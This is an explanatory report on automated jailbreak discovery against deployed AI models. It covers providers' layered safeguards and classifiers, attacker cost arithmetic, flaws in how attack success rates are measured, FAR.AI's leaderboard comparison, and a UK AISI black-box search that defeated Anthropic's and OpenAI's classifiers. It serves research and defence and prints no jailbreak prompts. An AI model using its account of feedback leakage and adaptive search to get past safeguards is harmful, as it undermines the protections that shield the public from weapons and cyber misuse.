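# Automated jailbreak discovery and the routing and monitoring defences of AI providers

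## Jailbreaks and the safeguards around a deployed model

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models to the public through apps and APIs (programming interfaces that let other software send requests to a model and receive its answers). Providers train each model to refuse to help with harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware or growing a dangerous virus, and they add other systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help these safeguards are meant to prevent.

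People can look for jailbreaks by hand or have software propose, test and select them with little or no human effort per attempt. The second approach is called automated jailbreak discovery. The search is now cheap against some models but still expensive against others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, put the difference in cost between leading models at more than a hundredfold.

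Providers define "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for unusual prompts that bypass any kind of safeguard on a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, limits the term to prompts that get around the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in that document on the model without the product's other safeguards, and it notes that they measure only one layer. A prompt that counts as a jailbreak in those tests can therefore still fail against the deployed product.

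### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot about novels and sets it up never to give away an ending. A wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of one detective story but fails with every other book is a narrow jailbreak, while a wording that works for any novel is a universal one.

Now suppose the library takes extra care and has the chatbot refuse all questions about the last third of any book, though most of them would spoil nothing. The probably harmless requests that a provider deliberately blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones are called a safety margin. Each harmless request that gets blocked is a false positive. A reader who coaxes out the plot of chapter 20 has bypassed the safeguard but still hasn't learned who committed the crime. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "minor" jailbreak, and the company placed every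 jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model reported by the end of June 2026 in that class.

There is no agreed standard for how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which it works, exceeds 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information throughout a process that takes many exchanges with the model, rather than one that gets it to say a single toxic thing once.

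The emphasis on many exchanges comes from Anthropic's expectation, stated in a May 2025 report, that anyone using a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A narrow jailbreak would stop working after a step or two.

This seems right for weapons of that kind but less convincing for cyberattacks, where a single output can be most of what an attacker needs. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. But reviewers may then raise the rating for one sufficiently bad output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

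Because the rating depends on a comparison with existing tools, it can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. One of Anthropic's worked examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every scanner already detects it.

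### One request, layer by layer

A user might ask a guarded model to look for security holes in a piece of software. People who defend computer systems routinely search for such holes, and many attacks also begin with this kind of search.

Before a request arrives, the provider may already know who pays for the account, how long it has existed and what it has been used for. Some providers adjust their safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from them. By contrast, trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards.

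Account checks depend on what the provider knows about its customers, which can be little. In June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. Many requests also come through other companies' products, so the provider knows the company but not the person typing. OpenAI recommends that developers who build on its models require their users to register, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, lists this as advice that the platform does not enforce.

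The next step is input screening, in which a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that can block requests and answers, processes the text of the request. Some classifiers instead use the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes the text. If the classifier's score is high enough, it flags the request, and the provider can refuse it or use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose.

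The text of our user's request doesn't establish whether he owns the software. This difficulty is part of the reason Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the cyber domain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Harmful cyber prompts closely resemble valuable defensive ones and look somewhat like ordinary programming requests.

A request that gets through reaches the main model, whose safety training may lead it to refuse. The model can use the whole conversation as context, including any claims, true or false, that the user has made about himself. Providers have made real progress here. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate the improvement, however. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically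 to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score low. Astra also still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Kramár and colleagues work on monitoring because they assume that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only safeguard.

Output screening applies the same kind of classifier to the answer, which helps because an innocent-looking request can produce an answer that is plainly harmful, and a useful answer to a dangerous question is hard to disguise. In practice, the input and output checks often form one system. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such checks quickly, summarises the system OpenAI described for preventing biological misuse of its GPT-5 thinking models: a fast classifier picks out messages on the relevant topics, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response. Together they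 cover user messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output.

The last layer is review after the fact. The provider can look for patterns across many requests or accounts (batch-level monitoring), and may notice that twenty unremarkable questions from three accounts together suggest misuse. It cannot take back answers it has already given, but it can close accounts and use what it finds to improve the earlier layers. This review requires the provider to retain data. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's review of the model's safety document, notes that Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5.

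Security engineers call this layering defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were adopting it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and fail independently, one in a thousand gets through all three. But that independence is not guaranteed. A wording that misleads one classifier may well mislead another trained on similar examples, and the extra layer then adds much less protection than the calculation suggests.

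The layers also protect some subjects better than others, because providers have put their dedicated classifiers and extra training into a few areas, especially biology and cyberattacks. Davies found that the same model resisted jailbreaks for hours on biological misuse but only for minutes on other harmful content. This explains much of the confusion over whether jailbreaking is easy, since people posting screenshots and people reading safety documents are often talking about different subjects.

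### What a search by software costs

Automated jailbreak discovery works by trial and error. A program sends a candidate prompt to the model, has an automatic judge score the answer, and keeps or discards the prompt before proposing more. Providers do this to their own models as a form of red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to improve them). OpenAI says intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks that it then closed off in GPT-5.6. An outsider attacking a deployed model normally has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal scores.

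The method works through repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that does very well against a single attempt can therefore do poorly against an automated attacker that keeps trying. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, in which the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

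Three things mostly decide what the search costs: the price of a query, how much the system's response reveals, and whether the account survives. A rough formula shows how they combine. Let *c* be the price of one attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *b* the chance that it gets the account closed, and *a* the cost of replacing the account. The expected cost of one success is then about

(*c* + *b* × *a*) / *p*.

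As a hypothetical example, if each attempt costs five cents and one in a thousand succeeds, a successful jailbreak costs $50 on average. If the provider also closes an account once every fifty attempts on average, and a new account costs $20, replacing accounts adds 40 cents to each attempt. A successful jailbreak then costs $450, although the model is no harder to fool.

*p* depends on how much the responses reveal. A search that gets only identical refusals is close to guessing. If the responses show which candidates came closer to succeeding, later candidates can improve on earlier ones, and *p* rises as the search goes on. Providers can't withhold all feedback, because honest customers need to know why a request failed. Anthropic's API, according to *Beyond Training*, reports a classifier's refusal as a distinct, machine-readable signal, and users of Fable 5, including anyone running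 a search, get a notice when the system blocks a request and hands it to another model.

Raising the price of a query to deter attackers makes every user pay more. Closing accounts can in principle affect only attackers, provided that the company picks the right accounts. Much of the interest in monitoring comes from this possibility.

### From hand-written prompts to dedicated classifiers

People wrote the first widely shared jailbreaks by hand and traded them on forums and social media. In 2022 researchers began to use one language model to write test prompts for another. In 2023 *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* made automated search for broadly effective attacks widely known. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, still used it as his reference point when he asked whether Anthropic had dealt with that class of attack. Providers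 began using dedicated classifiers in 2025. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May, and OpenAI put its two-stage system around GPT-5. Google DeepMind has since added activation-based classifiers to the public versions of Gemini.

### Why more depends on the safeguards in 2026

For most of this history, a successful jailbreak gave its user little that a determined person could not have found elsewhere. That has changed, most clearly in computer security. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. For its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security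 firm Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top tier.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of the two models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The result therefore shows what the model can do without those safeguards, but provides very little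 evidence of how well they work. With the safeguards on, a jailbreak would have to keep working through the long series of requests that such an attack requires.

The biological evidence is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while a group of 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. On another set of questions, about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold for a strong human expert. OpenAI treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats, but not to help experts create new ones. These are written tests, and the company acknowledges that studies of people in real laboratories may change its view.

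Anthropic's June 2026 releases show how much now depends on safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but the company offered Fable 5 to the general public and restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

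## Laboratory experiments and how they count success

Much of the public evidence on automated jailbreak discovery comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers choose a model to attack, a list of harmful requests and a number of attempts, and a judge (a person, a simple program or another AI model) decides which answers count as successes. The resulting attack success rate depends heavily on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as on the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, whose weights anyone can download. One kind of attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a keyword check and on 2.7% according to an AI judge.

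### The target and the requests

Open models are convenient to attack because they cost little to run, stay the same from one experiment to the next, and let researchers read their weights and internal scores. The results are harder to apply to commercial models because attackers normally lack that access. In *Claudini*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, AI agents improved on earlier attacks against open models. Their attacks reached success rates of up to 80% on one model, where earlier methods stayed below 50%, and 100% on another, up from 82%. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the development of attacks, but much weaker evidence about closed models, because the tests assumed access to the weights.

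Other experiments reach a commercial model through its API. Depending on the provider, the attack faces either the model's refusal training alone or some of the other layers of defence as well. A 10% success rate could therefore mean that the model stopped nine requests in ten by itself, or that a classifier blocked most of the requests that failed.

Success rates also depend on which requests are tested, and some requests labelled harmful are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, all of which were supposed to break the rules of major AI providers. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The earlier comparison had reported a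 success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering most of these requests would not clearly violate the policy.

Averaging results over even a well-chosen list of questions can hide the result for the subject that matters most. Davies found that a model resisted jailbreaks far longer on biological misuse than on other subjects. If only three questions in a hundred were about biology, the average would make such a model look weak.

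### How many attempts

The term "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that work. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, and many studies count a request if even one of many attempts worked. Anyone can raise such a rate by trying more often. The earlier calculation for a hundred attempts works for any number *k* of independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success is

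1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a safeguard fails once in 200 attempts (*p* = 0.5%), the chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts is about 99%. With *p* = 0.1% and 100 attempts, it is about 10%. For small *p*, an attacker needs roughly 0.7/*p* attempts for an even chance of success, which is about 140 attempts at *p* = 0.5% and 700 at *p* = 0.1%.

Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect without a jailbreak. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused all 50 harmful requests when they asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the AI judge. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

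Comparing the success rate of one attempt with that of many is close to meaningless, but researchers have published such comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had a single answer. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

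The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks better. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that could draw up to 25 answers per request beat one that got a single answer, by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the first attack lost by 16% to 66%. They also changed how the first attack organised its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

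A fairer test would try the unchanged requests the same number of times to measure how much the jailbreak adds, which may be little. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 the 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually varied answers. The success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests were harmless to begin with.

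### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Real requests differ in difficulty, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a list has 100 requests and the average chance of success per attempt is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, 100 attempts on each will succeed on about 63 of them. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one request will succeed, however many attempts are made.

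Real data fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attacks on several leading models. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance usually falls much more slowly, because a small number of requests have tiny odds of success on each attempt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found diminishing returns, with much of the increase occurring between a few sampled answers and a moderate number.

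Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a rule for the slower curve. After a large number *N* of attempts per request, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly

*C* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *C* and *α* depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the list of requests. If *α* is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts will still leave about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken.

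This matters when predicting the results of a large attack from a small test. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests and applied the simple formula to each request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, its estimated *p* is zero, so the formula predicts that every further attempt will fail too. The researchers' own method allows for requests with a very small but nonzero chance of success, and its predictions were off by less than two points.

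Attempts can also affect one another. A classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block an identical copy, so sending 1,000 copies may be little more likely to succeed than sending one. A search that learns from earlier answers can do better than the formula predicts, and a provider that notices the search can make later attempts less likely to succeed. Although the formula gives good reason to distrust single-attempt tests, it does not reliably predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

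An attacker sometimes needs more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares the usual rule, which counts a request if any attempt succeeds, with a stricter one that counts it only if every attempt does. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that a request counts after ten attempts is 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs a single working exploit, while the stricter one better fits someone who needs dozens of reliable answers over several weeks.

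A reported success rate can depend heavily on how successes are counted. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, reported a 97% success rate when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, attacked nine widely used models. That means 68 of 70 requests drew the highest harm score at least once. But each request had 360 chances to do so, because the experiment combined four attackers, nine targets and ten replies per conversation. For individual targets, the share of requests that reached the top score ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Between about 2% and 8% of individual replies reached the top score, depending on the subject.

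So the 97% is correct for the nine models together but too high for any single model. The large number of chances doesn't fully explain the result. When Hagendorff and colleagues used a model without such reasoning as the attacker on a sample of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score.

### Who decides what counts as a success

The keyword check behind the 96.0% figure searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers to that attack, they found that 31 only restated the request. The AI judge assessed whether each answer was specific and convincing, and almost none were. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave a success rate of 62.7%.

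AI judges can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared three AI judges with a dedicated classifier. The AI judges found between 6 and 65 of every 100 harmful answers, depending on the judge. The classifier found 97, but about one in six of the answers it counted as successes was not harmful.

Such errors would do less damage if they affected every model equally. With one attempt per request, the rate that a study reports is, on average,

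(share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. Suppose that on the first model the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be 60%. If the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures on the second model, the measured rate will be 46%. The second model will look safer, although both are equally easy to break.

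The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is to be credited with a false success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of being recorded as broken, by the same arithmetic as before. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, found this problem in practice. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers and corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its "successes" that were real. In one comparison, an attack that relied on a very large number of attempts had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

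The same audit found that four automated judges did little better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. This result overstates their weakness, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. They could also mark an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A corrected rate therefore measures how often a model tries to comply, which may be much more often than it gives useful help. Hagendorff and colleagues reserved their top score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, but they too could not confirm that all of the answers were accurate.

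### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a new defence often test it on a fixed list of published jailbreaks. This can overstate how well the defence works, because the designers may have trained it on similar examples, and a real attacker can study the defence and change approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

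Most of those 12 defences guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, rather than jailbreaks by the user. But the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attacker would need. A defence that fails this kind of test may still increase the resources an attack requires, which is much of what a provider wants from it.

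Google DeepMind reports a similar gap between old and new attacks. The classifier that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.41% of harmful cyber requests that used known jailbreaks, but 42.46% of those that used prompts written for the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier for the same task, missed 8.74% and 20.65% respectively. Someone testing only on known jailbreaks would have chosen the system that did worse on new ones. The miss rates on the new prompts might have been higher if the researchers had tuned those prompts against the classifier.

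An adaptive test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove much, because the search may have been weak. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### What the laboratory leaves out

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its audit because providers often change or withdraw them without notice, and because harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions, which would have interrupted the experiment. This was a sensible choice for a study of judges, but the audit therefore leaves out much of what protects a deployed model.

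A researcher can make 1,000 attempts on an open model running on their own computer without losing access. At the 0.5% chance of success per attempt used earlier, that almost guarantees a success. But if each failed attempt on a provider's service has a 2% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has only about a 20% chance of succeeding before losing the account. The laboratory success rate also leaves out the time and money needed to replace a closed account.

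The model in a laboratory experiment also stays the same after someone jailbreaks it. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can update its classifiers within days, and the attacker then has to search again. The published success rate still counts the old jailbreak as a success.

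## Tests against the safeguards of deployed models

Tests on deployed products are a better guide to what an outsider would face. The most systematic public comparison is the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against models from four companies and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model.

### How FAR.AI ran its comparison

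Timm and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used 72 requests for each of five kinds of harm: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions, which outside experts checked to ensure they had little legitimate use under any wording. The other half stated the harmful aim openly.

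The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The software drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. The team fixed every combination in advance, so no attack could adapt to a model's responses.

The 1,500 combinations went through three rounds of testing, because trying each one on every request and every model would have taken more than two million attempts. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests about one kind of harm, and then on at least half of 24 new requests. Those that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests and had to work on at least 75% of them to count as universal jailbreaks. This screening probably missed very few universal jailbreaks, because a combination with a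 75% success rate passes the first round about 97% of the time.

The team also avoided some mistakes common in laboratory studies. They sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak, to see whether repetition alone would work. In chemistry and explosives, where the outside experts disagreed most about how harmful the requests were, every model still refused almost all of them. The team counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request.

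Automated judges applied these rules, and the team compared their verdicts with human labels for 600 responses. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The count of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Two models broke and two did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
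|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work on several kinds of harm.

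But the expert's success rate was generally high where random search's was high, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and harm. An inexpensive random test therefore seems to be a good guide to where a model is weak, even though it greatly understates how weak the model is.

Grok and Gemini had poor results except in biology, where Timm and colleagues' cost estimates list no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), incorrectly describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information in every domain.

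Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, gives some reasons for the difference. Companies started with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Gleave also thinks the line between harmless and harmful is easier to draw in biology. In chemistry, international conventions already name the weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

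The automated judges missed a third of the real successes in biology. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. The errors can't be that uniform, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the judges' errors may explain some of the apparent resistance of Grok 4.5 and Gemini to biology jailbreaks.

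The same explanation doesn't work for the two strong models. The team randomly sampled 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are closely related to the models in the final test, and found no real jailbreak after a second review. The full test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

Comparing Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, suggests that safeguards don't automatically improve as models do. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. Davies had reached a similar conclusion from a public jailbreaking competition, in which models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. He attributes the larger improvements to companies' deliberate work on particular risks.

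Without a jailbreak, models almost always refused the requests that stated a harmful aim, but with one, these requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical questions. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers see little point in defending against stated intent, since an attacker can rephrase, and his less charitable one is that they have missed an easy improvement. The second seems more worrying for long projects, because someone who needs help for weeks will struggle to hide their purpose throughout.

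### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount the team spent on random search against the model, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found. The total was therefore about $3,650, and for Gemini about $5,000. Someone who needs only one jailbreak doesn't have to pay for all 63, but the first might cost them more than the average. Many of the 63 may also be small variations on one idea.

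Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, screens each cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 samples and stops at the first success. They also gave less credit for near-duplicates. Excluding biology, they estimate that a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the kind of harm. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

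The estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks is $24 in the launch statement but $206 in the second estimate, so no single figure is a reliable price for breaking a model. The order of the models is much more reliable, because Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under all the assumptions the team tried.

The $14,000 for the two strong models is a different kind of number. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share of working combinations in the whole pool is probably small but needn't be zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no success in 1,000 draws would be

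0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

With 95% confidence, the share of combinations that work is no higher than about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try more than 300 on average to find one. FAR.AI's minimum is the estimated price of a search limited to that pool. The minimum is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found no working combination.

The "more than a hundredfold" difference between models therefore comes from comparing a measured cost with a lower limit. The ratio is at least 240 for Grok but only about 50 for Gemini, although the true ratio for Gemini could be far larger.

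These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They include the price of queries, but not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing closed accounts (*b* × *a* in the formula from the first section). An attacker without that software would pay more, at least the first time.

### The Minimal Standard

A GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's answer is to start with a low bar, its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with the five kinds of harm. Version 1.0 excludes searches that adapt to the target, partly because they cost too much to run on this scale.

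Timm and colleagues argue that developers whose models fail can meet the standard with publicly described defences that other companies already use, including screening requests and answers and monitoring the model's reasoning before it replies. Passing shows only that a model resisted these attacks, and FAR.AI states that it does not make the model secure.

I find the argument for such a bar convincing mainly because attackers can choose their model.

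If Claude refuses a request, the user can take it to Grok, in which case strong safeguards at one company achieve little. How much this matters depends on whether the weaker model is capable enough to help, and on open models, which FAR.AI left out of the first version while it works out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model.

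A low bar for resisting attacks also doesn't account for the effect on honest users, since a provider could pass by refusing every question about chemistry. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is meant to measure both. It combines tests of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques with tests of whether models still answer harmless questions.

### How the companies replied

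Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

Shah has a point, because Timm and colleagues measured how many requests a jailbreak works on and how detailed the answers are, but did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. The industry has since moved towards grading jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale in November that, like Anthropic's draft, also rates the new capability a jailbreak provides.

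A jailbroken model might give worse answers than an unrestricted one. In an experiment with a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 92%. But researchers at Anthropic later found that this loss almost disappears in newer, more capable models. The loss is therefore an unreliable safeguard, and it is unlikely to explain why one model had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another had none.

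Companies also disagree about what counts as severe. According to Gleave, one developer treated a type of jailbreak as a top-priority emergency, while another said fixing the same kind of problem was not on its roadmap.

Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes some of the newer models Google and OpenAI have since released. In the November 2026 results, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%. These figures are the chances of one success, so they don't show whether FAR.AI's methods would still find universal jailbreaks in Google's models. They do suggest that a difference between the two companies remains, at least in chemistry.

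### An automated search that could adapt

FAR.AI deliberately left out the kind of attack most likely to succeed against a strong defence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tried such an attack several months earlier. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reported that a fully automated search with only black-box access had beaten both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the research paper on the method, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, each query revealed only whether the classifier had flagged it.

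The institute tested the resulting jailbreaks on questions about biological misuse that were not used in the search, and scored the answers by the technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's system, the search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. It raised the average score from zero to 25.5%, and basic additional prompting raised it to 68%. Against OpenAI's classifier, the search took about 800,000 queries, cost $210 and reached an average score of 75.6%. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had achieved this, though OpenAI limited its statement to searches that did not start from attacks written by people.

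The $330 pays only for the queries. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

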